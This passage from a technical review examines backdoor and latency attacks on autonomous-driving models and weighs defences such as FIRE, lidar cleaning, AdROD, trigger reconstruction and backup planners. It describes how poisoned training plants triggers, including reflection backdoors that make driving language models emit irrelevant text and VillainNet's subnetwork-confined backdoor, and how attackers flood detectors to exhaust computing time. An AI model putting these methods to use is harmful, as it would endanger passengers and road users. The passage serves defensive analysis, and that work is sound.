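In an invented example with two activations, clean images average (2, 3), the first suspicious image gives (8, 5) and its blurred copy gives (4, 5). The suspicious image differs from the clean average by (6, 2) and from its blurred copy by (4, 0). The mean of these differences is (5, 1), and subtracting it from the suspicious image's activations leaves (3, 4). If the same scene without a trigger would have given (3, 5), FIRE has removed the trigger's effect but also some of the real content. With more images,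 the differences in content average out and the trigger's shift remains.

FIRE tries the subtraction at five depths, earliest first, and keeps the first result that changes the network's answer. If each of the network's four main blocks accounts for a quarter of a full pass, FIRE needs about two passes when the first attempt changes the answer and 4.5 when it has to try all five depths. Its measured times of 11 to 27 ms per image are four to six times ShrinkPad's. It also needs a one-off preparation of about a quarter of a second.

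The table gives the average share of triggered images that each method led the network to read correctly.

| Method | Animals and vehicles | Traffic signs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2% | 8% | – |
| ZIP | 38% | 41% | 1.4–1.6 s |
| ShrinkPad | 58% | 41% | 3–5 ms |
| FIRE, first triggered image | 23% | 56% | 11–27 ms |
| FIRE, tenth triggered image | 72% | 66% | 11–27 ms |

Over all 21 configurations, FIRE averaged 34% on the first triggered image and 70% on the tenth. It beat ZIP in only 9 configurations on the first image, but in all 21 by the tenth. It also lost to ShrinkPad in 17 configurations on the first image. Performance on the first image matters on the road because the first encounter with a trigger may be the only one. The ten frames a camera delivers within a second show nearly the same scene, so the scene content wouldn't average out as it did with ten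 different photographs.

FIRE also relies on another program to pick out the suspicious images. Ahlers and colleagues suggest SCALE-UP, whose extra passes would add to the computation. In one set of their tests, accuracy on the tenth image fell by about four points when 20% of the images treated as suspicious were harmless. In a car where triggers are rare, almost all flagged images would be harmless. FIRE would then learn the wrong shift, and because it looks for a correction that changes the answer, it could turn a correct reading into a wrong one.

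FIRE may be more useful after someone has found the backdoor. A developer who knows the trigger can produce the pairs, work out the shift accurately and send it to the fleet as a stopgap while preparing a clean model. No one has yet shown that this works on a driving model. The evidence comes from small-image classifiers run on an A100, and a network that plans a path may not encode a trigger as a single shift.

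### Defences built for driving

Some security researchers have designed defences specifically for vehicles and timed them on suitable hardware. These defences mainly protect against adversarial objects and sensor interference, not backdoors.

*Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against objects that stop a detection network from reporting a parked car. The laser still hits the car, so its points remain in the lidar data. The defence removes the road surface, groups the remaining points and looks for a car-like group ahead that the network has not reported. A generative model then estimates where the surface of a hidden car would be. The defence deletes points too far from that surface and passes the cleaned data to the detection network.

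One of the four attacks Zhang and colleagues tested was a backdoor. Its trigger was a ball with a radius of 0.4 metres on the roof of the target car. The network found only 11% of the hidden cars without the defence and 88% to 93% with it, depending on distance. The defended network still found 87% when the researchers trained the generative model only on two other attacks. With a real ball on a real car, the rate was 87% to 90% in three locations, though with just 30 frames in each.

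Detection and defence together took about 55 ms on an RTX 6000 workstation GPU, or 31 ms with a faster detection network, so the defence adds at most 31 ms on that GPU. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer closer to what a vehicle carries, the totals were 120 ms and 90 ms with the faster network. Ten frames a second allows 100 ms per frame, so the slower version cannot keep up and the faster one leaves only 10 ms for everything else. The method also relies on the hidden object having a predictable shape, and it does not protect against a backdoor in a camera model or a path planner.

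The fastest detector, *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), is the least likely to help against backdoors. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras, and each frame with the one before, to catch blur caused by sound waves, stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digitally inserted ghost objects. A check takes 0.16 ms on a Quadro RTX 5000, another workstation GPU. The detector identified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but the tests took place in a simulator and used the same three attacks it was trained on. A traffic cone that serves as a backdoor trigger is a real object that looks the same from every camera and stays in place from one frame to the next, so the detector has no inconsistency to find.

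*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends object detection against printed patches that hide objects such as stop signs. An attacker tunes such a patch to one network. AdROD therefore runs ten variants of the network, each with small random changes to its weights and a matching shuffle of pixels within small blocks of the image. A patch that fools the original network usually does not fool all ten. On a private road, the undefended detector missed a patched stop sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres away. With all ten variants running, the sign was missed in 2.5% of frames over the whole approach.

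Running them all the time takes 13.1 passes per frame. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older computer of the same family as the Orin, this cuts the rate from 67 frames a second to 5.4. Wu and colleagues therefore offer an on-demand mode. A simple tracker follows each object, and the variants start only if a tracked object vanishes abruptly for three frames. They run one after another until one of them finds the object again. With k variants, a frame takes

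1.03 + 1.21k passes

and when no object has vanished it takes 1.03. During the outdoor attack the average was 5.08 passes, or about three variants per frame, and the sign disappeared in 5.8% of frames. But an engineer has to plan for the worst case, and with all ten variants running the on-demand mode costs as much as the permanent one.

Wu and colleagues did not test backdoors. All ten variants keep the original weights, so a backdoor in those weights would probably survive in each of them, although the pixel shuffling might break up a finely patterned trigger. The tracker could still help, because it would detect that a stop sign had vanished, whatever the cause. If no variant recovers the object, the system issues a warning. But this works only if the network detected the object at least once before the backdoor hid it.

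### How many false alarms a vehicle would raise

A 1% false alarm rate sounds low, but a camera produces a great many frames:

false alarms per hour = frames per second × 3,600 × false alarm rate

At 10 frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 360 false alarms an hour for each camera, or one every ten seconds. Eight separately checked cameras would produce 2,880 an hour. If a car drives for an hour a day and meets a real trigger once in 1,000 days, a single camera would raise 360,000 false alarms for each genuine one, so a single alarm is almost no evidence of an attack.

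Cutting this to one false alarm in 1,000 hours would require a rate of 1 in 36 million frames. Published tests are far too small to establish that. Sahu and colleagues had no false alarms in 1,780 harmless samples, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, which would mean 60 alarms an hour.

The usual remedy is to wait until several frames in a row look suspicious. Errors in neighbouring frames are correlated, since a billboard that looks suspicious now will probably still look suspicious a tenth of a second later. Requiring n suspicious frames therefore doesn't reduce a false alarm rate of p all the way to pⁿ, as it would if the errors were independent. The table compares independent errors with a case in which each falsely flagged frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another. It assumes 10 frames a second, a 1% false alarm rate and a detector that catches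 90% of triggered frames and whose misses are independent.

| Suspicious frames required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, 50% repeat | Extra delay | Distance at 120 km/h | Triggers caught at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 360 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 180 | 100 ms | 3.3 m | 81% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 90 | 200 ms | 6.7 m | 73% |

Checking three frames works well if errors are independent, giving one false alarm in 28 hours. In the more realistic case, where errors cluster, there are still 90 false alarms an hour, and the check takes 200 ms. A developer would need to measure how errors cluster on real roads before relying on this method.

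When Wu and colleagues set AdROD's tracker to react after one missing frame, the sign disappeared in 3.3% of frames, but ordinary flickers in detection kept starting the variants. With a wait of five frames, the sign disappeared in 7.9% of frames. In simulation, the three-frame version never missed a stop sign at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h it occasionally missed one, and did so more often when the detector ran at 5 to 10 frames a second, because three frames then take longer to arrive. The permanent version did not miss any.

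### What a vehicle can do with an alarm

With this many false alarms, the response must do little harm when nothing is wrong. Correcting the output is the most attractive option because the car keeps driving. Ahlers and colleagues argue that it is the only acceptable option for traffic signs, since a vehicle can't just discard the image and carry on. A good correction also leaves harmless inputs unchanged, and the lidar defence comes fairly close to this. Zhang and colleagues tested it in simulated scenes with bus shelters, billboards and barriers, chosen because they might cause errors, and the system reported a non-existent car in 0% to 2.1% of frames.

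The vehicle can also briefly give less weight to the suspect sensor and rely on the others. This is easier in a modular system, where lidar and radar have their own processing. In a single network that combines all sensors, the backdoor acts after the data are combined. It can make the network ignore accurate lidar data, so an independent check has to come from a separate program.

The last resort is a fallback, which is what the vehicle does when its normal driving function can't be trusted, such as slowing and stopping safely. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt or a backup controller with prepared manoeuvres such as parking, but leave both to future work. If the alarm goes off 90 times an hour, the car can't stop every time, and an unexpected stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. An attacker who learned what sets off the alarm could also use it to halt traffic. It would make more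 sense to start with a mild response, such as a longer gap to the car in front, and stop only if the alarm persists or another sensor confirms it.

Caution can make a vehicle drive worse even without alarms. Sahu and colleagues tested two driving models on one simulated route, and one of them, Interfuser, has a safety controller that restricts its commands. When the stronger version of the ghost-object attack was used in every frame, Interfuser scored 50 out of 100 and the other model scored 5. But with no attack, Interfuser made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route, while the other model finished without a fault.

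### Radar braking as cheap protection

Direct radar and sonar braking, as in the PerceptIn shuttles, needs the least computing of any protection because it doesn't examine the driving model and so takes no forward passes. If a world model erases a delivery rider from its prediction, as in the attack by Shuai and colleagues, a radar that detects the rider can still trigger the brakes. Direct braking can also protect against the cruise-control backdoor that Burbano and colleagues demonstrated, if the brakes engage while there is still enough room to stop.

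Radar braking would miss a backdoor that makes the car swerve into an empty lane, misread the position of lane markings or ignore a red light at a clear junction, because there may be nothing ahead until it is too late. It also cannot prevent needless hard braking, which puts the car behind at risk. Comparing the planned path with a map or a second lane detector could catch some of these cases.

A separate sensor check can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues warn against braking merely because lidar shows an unexplained group of points, since snow, fog and billboards also produce them, and they note that attackers have deceived several types of sensor at once. But to defeat this check, an attacker with a backdoored model would have to tamper with the model and fool the radar on the same stretch of road, which is much harder than doing either alone. For a carmaker that can run only one defence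 in the vehicle, an independent brake is the best choice on present evidence, even though it covers only some of the possible attacks.

The table lists the added cost per frame of each defence, on top of the network it protects unless marked as a total.

| Defence | Added cost per frame | Tested on | What it catches | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, by Gao and colleagues | 10 passes (6.1 ms) | K80 GPU, small images | Triggers that override the whole picture | Only beside a small classifier |
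| SCALE-UP, by Guo and colleagues | 5 passes (about 5% more time) | Small images | Most tested triggers, unless the attacker prepares for it | Only beside a small classifier |
| ZIP | 1.4–1.6 s in total | A100 GPU, small images | 39% of triggered images corrected | No |
| ShrinkPad | Very little (3–5 ms in total) | A100 GPU, small images | 52% corrected, with wide variation | Yes, but unreliable |
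| FIRE, by Ahlers and colleagues | 3–5 passes (11–27 ms in total) | A100 GPU, small images | 34% corrected at first contact, 70% by the tenth image | Only beside a small classifier, with a separate detector |
| Lidar cleaning, by Zhang and colleagues | 90–120 ms in total | Jetson AGX Orin | Hidden cars, including those hidden by one backdoor | Barely |
| AD², by Sahu and colleagues | 0.16 ms | Quadro RTX 5000 GPU, simulator | Three kinds of camera interference, probably no backdoors | Yes, but for other attacks |
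| AdROD, permanent, by Wu and colleagues | 12 passes | Jetson AGX Xavier | Patches that hide objects; untested on backdoors | No |
| AdROD, on demand | 0.03 passes when idle, up to 12 under attack | Jetson AGX Xavier | The same, after a three-frame wait | Only if the computer can absorb the peaks |
| Direct radar and sonar braking | None | PerceptIn shuttles | Solid obstacles ahead, whatever the cause | Yes |

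## Can an attacker use up the vehicle's computing time?

Some defences barely fit within a vehicle's computing limits, and an attacker can exploit that. A latency attack slows the software, often without making its answers wrong. In *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to a 2021 experiment whose inputs made Microsoft's Azure translator respond 6,000 times more slowly. They warn that designs that save computing on easy inputs are especially vulnerable, because an attacker can supply hard ones.

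Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the field, give a formula for how far an attacker must slow one stage of the software. Let T be the normal latency, D the time limit, f the stage's share of T and A the factor by which the attack slows it. If the stages run one after another, the vehicle misses its limit when

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

The XPeng car's model takes 83 ms of a 100 ms budget. Suppose one stage accounts for a tenth of that, or 8.3 ms. An attacker would have to make this stage take about three times as long to use up the spare 17 ms. If the manufacturer adds a check that takes 10 ms, only 7 ms remain, and making the stage take about 1.8 times as long is enough. A check whose running time depends on the picture also gives the attacker another stage to slow down.

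### Flooding the object detector

Many object detectors first propose a large number of overlapping candidate boxes. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes others that overlap it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes. This takes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n candidates, which is about 5,000 for 100 candidates and 200 million for 20,000.

An attacker can therefore alter an image so that the detector proposes thousands of phantom objects. *Overload* (2023) did this to YOLOv5, a widely used fast detector, on a small Jetson NX computer. One version of the detector normally took 16.4 ms per image, and the attack produced more than 20,000 phantoms in over 90% of images. The survey reports a slowdown of up to tenfold.

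Some newer detectors have no suppression step and take the same time for every image. The phantoms then add work for the tracker, the program that matches each new detection to objects it is already following. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a Jetson AGX Orin. With a barely visible alteration to the image and a common tracker, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long, and no frame missed its 33 ms deadline. With an alteration four times as strong and a different tracker, they took 13.5 times as long, and every frame missed its deadline.

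*Latency NMS Attacks* gives good reason to doubt the more dramatic figures. It re-tested four published attacks and found very limited effects in realistic settings. According to the survey, the attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the same detector, so an attacker would need to know the exact model. *Latency NMS Attacks* also concluded that the attacks could not produce enough candidates to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 ms when suppression runs on a GPU.

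*Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) found that two of the same attacks pushed detectors past 33 ms even on an A100. The two results are compatible, because a delay can push processing time past a 33 ms limit and still be far too small to push it past a 100 ms one. Smaller delays also matter for a car with only 17 ms to spare.

### Backdoors that make a model talk

*ReasonBreak* (2026) found that latency rises almost linearly with the length of a language-based driving model's reasoning, because the model writes it one word or word fragment at a time. Alpamayo 1, described in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), writes its reasoning before it generates the path, so extra words delay the path.

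In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that exploits this. They used DriveLM, a dataset of questions and answers about driving scenes, each shown by six cameras. In 10% of the training images, they laid a faint reflection of a car, bus, bicycle, motorbike, bird or person over the front view and put irrelevant text before the correct answer. The text was either the opening of a "funny story" or a notice that the model needed an update. They trained two models on the altered data, Qwen2-VL with 2 billion weights and LLaMA-Adapter with 7 billion.

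An attack succeeded if the model produced the irrelevant text when shown a reflection. The table gives the range across the six reflected objects, with the average in brackets.

| Model | Funny story | Update notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0–22% (5%) | 12–46% (32%) |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 13–28% (21%) | 22–43% (34%) |

These rates are modest for a backdoor, but they rose with more poisoned data. With a bicycle reflection, LLaMA-Adapter's rate rose from 3% when 5% of the data was poisoned to 71% when 20% was. Liu and colleagues report identical figures for the two texts at every poisoning level except 10%, which suggests that they did not test the texts separately at the other levels.

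They measured the delay only in words. In their example, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words (about 30%) when images contained a motorbike reflection, the trigger for the story. Only 28% of those images set off the backdoor. If these account for the whole increase, each added an average of about 186 words.

The delay in seconds depends on the model and the computer. Alpamayo 1.5 took about 17 ms per word or fragment on a workstation GPU. At that speed, 186 extra words would take at least 3.2 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 44 metres in that time. But the normal answer of 177 words would already take 3 seconds, so no car could wait for it before steering. The attack threatens a model that normally writes a short text before it plans. Liu and colleagues did not test such a model, only ones that answered questions on servers and did not drive.

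In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they reasoned. One of the two quickest models took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue a command, and by then the car had moved about 4 metres from where the camera took the last image the model had received.

### How few attacks have reached vehicle hardware

The survey by Gu and colleagues lists 13 representative attacks on perception and records where researchers measured each one.

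| Where measured | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle testbed | 1 | Messages between vehicles delay each frame by more than 3 seconds |
| The hardware that would run the model | 4 | Projected patterns delay perception by up to 8.1 seconds |
| Desktop GPUs | 1 | Phantom objects raise latency from 15.2 to 41.4 ms |
| Simulated driving | 2 | A slowed tracker leads to crashes in about 95% of runs |
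| The model alone | 5 | Suppression takes up to 550% longer |

None of the 13 took place on a public road. The testbed attack in *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) works only on vehicles that combine sensor data from one another, so a car that relies only on its own sensors is not exposed.

Only two of the 13 attacks tamper with the model instead of its input. One is a backdoor that prolongs suppression when a trigger appears. Its developers tested it only on the model. The other flips 31 bits in a detector's stored weights and slows it by up to 71.6 ms, about 20 times its normal latency. The survey covers the reflection backdoor separately, among attacks on language models. There is therefore less evidence that a backdoor could slow a vehicle than that one could misdirect it.

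### Capping the work

The most dependable defence is a fixed limit on how much work a stage accepts. It doesn't have to recognise an attack, so it works equally well against an altered image and a backdoor. The limit has to apply before the step that takes a lot of computing time. The re-tested attacks left 152 to 300 boxes after suppression, and a limit of 10 cut this to between 6 and 8. But the software applied that limit after suppression, so it reduced the tracker's work without reducing the time spent on suppression.

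A low limit can also discard real objects. In the TrackFlood experiments, Gu and colleagues tried such a limit between the detector and the tracker. It brought latency back to within 1% of normal for one detector, but let through only 42% of the detections in unaltered images, which is too few for a car in a crowded street.

A limit inside the tracker worked better. According to the survey, a system called TrackShield cut tracking time under attack from 140 ms to 6.3 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, and cut the share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline from 100% to 0.7%. It added about 1 ms per frame. However, it did not restore tracking accuracy, and in a test with another tracker, an unprotected step before the limit still took almost 11 seconds.

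For written reasoning, a developer can work out the limit directly. If the rest of the model takes T_rest and each word takes t, the longest text that fits is

n = (D − T_rest)/t

With a 250 ms limit, 80 ms for everything else and 17 ms per word, the model can write 10 words. The program that runs the model has to enforce this limit, because the model may not follow an instruction to be brief. The limit can also cut off the useful part of an answer. The reflection backdoor puts the story first, so the model would reach the limit before it got to the useful part.

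Losing that text may have little effect on driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave two driving models contradictory reasoning about the same scene, with instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as a model had either a view of the scene or data on the car's recent motion. A better solution is to let the car act without waiting for the text. *TacitVLA* (2026) measured 127 ms per action without written text and 269 ms when the action had to wait for it, both in simulated driving on an H100 data-centre GPU.

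### Deadlines and a backup planner

A vehicle can also set a deadline for the main model and switch to a simpler backup planner if the model is late. The deadline must leave enough time for the backup to run. If the backup takes 10 ms and the car needs a path within 100 ms, the switch must happen by 90 ms. The backup must also run on computing capacity that the stalled model can't occupy. Running the backup in every cycle avoids a late start but uses computing capacity even when the main model is on time.

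Liu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup planner when an answer is unusually long. This would limit the delay from their backdoor, but the car would then drive on the weaker planner whenever the trigger appeared. If the backup stops the car, the next manoeuvre can be slower too. In *DrivingBench*, the Corolla's steering took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a change when the car was stationary and 1.9 seconds when it was already rolling.

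### Training a detector to ignore phantoms

Wang and colleagues, in *Can’t Slow Me Down*, tried to stop the detector from producing phantoms in the first place. They trained it on images altered to create phantoms, together with the correct answers, and concentrated the alterations on the background, where phantoms form most easily. They also fitted the training to the computer. For C candidate boxes, the detector meets its limit if

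αC²/S + βC/B < D − T_network

Here S is the speed at which the GPU compares boxes, B is the rate at which data moves between the GPU and the main processor, T_network is the time the network itself takes, and α and β are measured constants. The first term dominates on small vehicle-type computers and the second on desktop GPUs. Training continues until the number of boxes during an attack falls below what the device can handle.

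On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. It also brought processing times close to normal on a desktop RTX 4070 Ti Super and the A100.

The training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. YOLOv5's score fell from 73.3 to 68.9 out of 100 on a general set of photographs, which might be tolerable, but from 50.7 to 34.6 on driving images. Under attack, the trained detector scored 25 to 29 on driving images, compared with 5 to 8 for the original. Even so, losing about a third of the detector's accuracy on every journey to guard against a rare event is a bad trade-off for a car. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the training removes a backdoor.

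### Checks that run only on suspicious frames

A cheaper idea, as in AdROD's on-demand mode, is to run the full check only when a quick screening finds something wrong. In an invented example, the driving model takes 80 ms, the screening 1 ms and the full check 30 ms, with a limit of 100 ms. If 2% of frames look suspicious, the average time per frame is

80 + 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 81.6 ms

An attacker can remove this apparent 18 ms margin by making every frame look suspicious. Each frame then takes the full 111 ms, which is 11 ms too long. If the camera delivers ten frames a second and the computer processes them in order, the delay grows to 1.1 seconds after 100 frames. A car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres in that time.

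The survey describes an attack of this kind on a non-vehicle system, where a device handles easy images itself and sends uncertain ones to a remote server. Small changes to the images raised the share sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. Twelve ways of cleaning the images failed to prevent this once the attacker took them into account.

The full check must therefore fit even if it runs on every frame, so in this example it can take at most 19 ms. Skipping the check when time runs out would keep the car on schedule, but an attacker could then use decoys to use up the time available for it just before the real trigger appears. If the developer can split the check into two halves of 15 ms and run one half per frame, each frame takes 96 ms, which is within the limit. The car then gets a result for every second frame at most, and gets it one frame later.

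## How is a backdoor found and removed away from the vehicle?

A thorough search for a backdoor runs the model thousands of times, which no car can do with 17 ms to spare per frame. The developer's data centre can. But nothing the developer learns there protects a vehicle until a repaired model reaches it. The average vehicle stays exposed for

T = T_find + T_repair + T_validate + T_permit + T_install

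T_find starts on the day the tampered model ships. The clock for the repair starts when somebody finds the backdoor.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer who scans a finished model doesn't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, starts from the wrong answer and works backwards. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes how the best-known method, Neural Cleanse, does this for an image classifier. The defender takes a few clean images x and picks a label y that an attacker might have wanted. A program then searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, that minimise

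loss(M(x covered by p through m), y) + σ × size of m

M is the model. The first term is small when the model gives the label y to every covered image. The second penalises large masks, and the program gradually raises σ to shrink the mask. It then repeats the search for every other label. Some mask works for every label, since covering a whole picture with a stop sign makes it a picture of a stop sign. The defender suspects a backdoor if one label needs an exceptionally small mask.

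Each label needs its own search, so the search time grows with the number of labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours for a model with 1,286 labels. At that rate, a classifier for the 43 kinds of sign in GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset, would take about ten minutes. The time grows faster if the backdoor affects only certain objects, such as stop signs that the classifier misreads as speed limits, because the defender then has to try every pair of labels. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) timed a search of this kind at 2,775 seconds for ten labels, nearly as long as the 3,060 seconds it took to train the model. With 43 labels, it would take about 14 hours. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes a variant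 that searches without fixing a target label, so its search time doesn't depend on the number of labels.

A driving model outputs a path and has no set of labels to search through, so a developer would have to list dangerous behaviours, such as swerving left or failing to brake, and search for a trigger for each. The amount of computing looks manageable. *InverTune* (2025) found that trigger reconstruction on models that match images with text usually settles within a few hundred steps. Suppose a search takes 500 steps, each step uses 32 scenes, and each scene takes three times as long as a forward pass. The XPeng model needed 74 ms per forward pass on a data-centre GPU, and at that speed the search for one behaviour would take about an hour.

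The method's assumptions are a bigger problem than the computing it needs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method assumes a small trigger that always looks much the same. A manoeuvre by two nearby cars is not small and does not always look the same. The report summarises a contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones. On the scale used earlier for SCALE-UP, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best trigger-reconstruction entries scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on image classifiers, and 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors. These are good scores, but for models with triggers of the kind the method assumes. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes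 newer attacks in which one trigger makes objects vanish, appear and change label across the whole scene, and points out that most defences assume a single label per image.

Scans also raise false alarms. *TABOR* (2019) found "triggers" that worked on a traffic-sign classifier even though nobody had planted them. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and trace them to shortcuts in the training data, as when a model learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. A carmaker would probably want to fix such a weakness anyway, but it can't treat every alarm as evidence of sabotage.

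For a model that writes text, a defender can reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger. In the IARPA contest, the program BAIT tried each possible word fragment as the start of the output and checked whether the model continued it with the same text regardless of the prompt. It separated backdoored from clean language models perfectly in the contest and scored 0.98 on a wider set of 125 models. This method might catch the reflection backdoor by Liu and colleagues, which always produces the same story or notice, but not a backdoor that changes only the path.

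The fastest scans examine only the model's weights. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports 1.13 ms per model for one dataset, and 4.84 ms on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. A vehicle could run such a scan, but repeating it there is unnecessary because the weights don't change during a journey. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models and is much less effective on large ones.

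### Outside reports and fleet recordings

The developer can skip the search if someone outside the company reports the tampering. For example, a labelling firm that discovers one of its annotators altered recordings can name the files, and the developer can look up which models it trained on them. This takes minutes if the developer has good records of every dataset and checkpoint, but without them it has to suspect every model.

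Researchers are more likely to report an attack method than a particular tampered model. The code for VillainNet, for example, is public, and Oygenblik (2025) notes in *VillainNet Presented at CCS25* that it earned the conference's badge for reproducible results. A developer who reads such a paper learns what to look for but still has to search for any tampered models.

The fleet is the other source. If a car swerves for no reason, the developer can replay the recording through the suspect model and an independently trained one and see where their paths differ. An engineer can then edit objects out of the scene one at a time. If the path returns to normal when a traffic cone disappears, the cone is probably the trigger. This works for triggers that reconstruction would miss, but only if the recording reaches the developer.

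Most raw recordings never do. At a terabyte per ten-hour day, the rate of PerceptIn's shuttles, 30 seconds of driving fill 0.8 gigabytes and take 11 minutes to send at 10 megabits a second. The few kilobytes an hour that the shuttles sent live could reveal a swerve but not the cone that caused it. If N vehicles each meet the trigger λ times a day, and a share s of those encounters reaches the developer, the expected wait for k useful clips is

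T_find = k / (N × λ × s)

In the earlier example, 10,000 vehicles each meet the trigger once in 1,000 days, so the backdoor takes effect ten times a day. If every vehicle uploads one random 30-second clip from a ten-hour day, s is 1 in 1,200, and the developer waits 120 days for the first clip and 600 days for five. If the vehicles instead save clips of hard braking and sudden swerves, and this catches half of the encounters, five clips arrive in a day. An attacker can evade this rule with a behaviour that doesn't set it off, such as driving steadily through a red light. The formula also assumes that somebody recognises that the clips show a backdoor.

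### VillainNet: a backdoor in one subnetwork out of many

Some models, such as supernets, make the search much larger. A supernet is a network from which the software can pick a smaller subnetwork at any moment, all sharing one set of weights. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that drives slowly in a storm, so it has time to use a large, accurate subnetwork, and switches to a quicker one in sunshine. A supernet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks.

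Shared weights ought to make a backdoor easy to find. When Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned a supernet in the usual way, they could detect the backdoor in all 1,000 subnetworks they sampled, so a defender would have needed to test only one. VillainNet confines the backdoor to a target subnetwork. During training, the attacker shows images with the trigger to the target and to a randomly chosen subnetwork, and adjusts the shared weights to reduce

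p × (target's error against the attacker's label) + δ × (other subnetwork's error against the correct label)

The constant p sets the strength of the attack. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two subnetworks differ, for instance in how much arithmetic they need. Training therefore pushes a very different subnetwork strongly toward correct outputs, while a similar one may learn some of the backdoor.

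The experiments used two supernets and two sets of small images, GTSRB, which shows traffic signs, and CIFAR-10, which shows ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The trigger was a coloured square in 10% of the training images. The attack succeeded between 75.0% and 99.9% of the time on the 24 target subnetworks. Half of them reached at least 99%, the rate usually quoted for the attack, and the mean was 98% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on GTSRB. Other subnetworks mostly gave the attacker's label no more often than chance, although in one test the largest subnetwork gave it 72% of the time despite not being the target.

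To measure how hard the backdoor is to find, the researchers sampled 1,000 subnetworks for each of 12 versions of the attack on one traffic-sign supernet. They counted a subnetwork as revealing if it responded to the trigger clearly more often than an untampered one. Depending on the version, between 4 and 67 of the 1,000 were revealing. A defender who picks subnetworks at random would therefore need an average of 15 tries (1,000/67) in the easiest case and 250 (1,000/4) in the hardest. The mean over the 12 versions is 66 tries, raised by a few hard cases, and the median is about 30. To have a 95% chance of success, a defender would need about 196 tries where the average is 66, and nearly 750 where it is 250.

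"66 times the compute" therefore means 66 scans instead of the one an ordinary model needs. If a scan of a traffic-sign classifier takes ten minutes, 66 scans take about 11 hours on one GPU, and 250 take less than two days. Training a supernet often takes more than 1,000 GPU hours, according to Oygenblik and colleagues, so a company that can train one has enough compute for the search. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* calls the search infeasible, which is correct for scanning all 10¹⁹ subnetworks but too pessimistic for 66 scans.

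But 66 may be too low, because the researchers used the real trigger to count the subnetworks that reveal the backdoor. In the hardest case, none of the 1,000 sampled subnetworks responded to the trigger more than about 11% of the time. A scanner that has to reconstruct the trigger would probably miss a response that weak.

A manufacturer can do better than random sampling by scanning only the subnetworks the car uses, since it wrote the rule for choosing them. The attacker has to learn that rule to aim the backdoor. If the car uses only six subnetworks, six scans cover them all. The driving model that Pei and colleagues scheduled had only three settings.

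The experiments used only classifiers of small still images, with no object detector, planner or car, so they provide little evidence about production vehicles. VillainNet works only on a model that switches between subnetworks, and the paper names no production car that uses one. The paper therefore doesn't support the Georgia Tech announcement's warning that the attack can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, or its scenario of hackers holding passengers hostage.

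### Cheap repairs: an older model or fewer neurons

The easiest repair is to return to a model from before the tampering. This needs no training or data, and it loses only the accuracy the newer model had gained. A developer who keeps old releases can have the replacement ready at once, although it still has to work with the rest of the car's current software. The older model must also be free of the backdoor. It probably is if somebody poisoned last month's recordings, but a backdoor that came with an open-source checkpoint may be in every release built on that checkpoint.

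Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor. One method, Fine-Pruning, deletes neurons that clean images hardly activate and then trains the model briefly on clean data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) tested it against six attacks on an image classifier. Fine-Pruning cut the success rate of four attacks to below 0.5% but left the other two at 99%, and accuracy fell from about 62% to 58%. Another method, CLP, uses only the network's weights and needs no data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), CLP was tested against an attack that used reflections as the trigger. It left the classifier with 24% accuracy, and the backdoor still worked every time.

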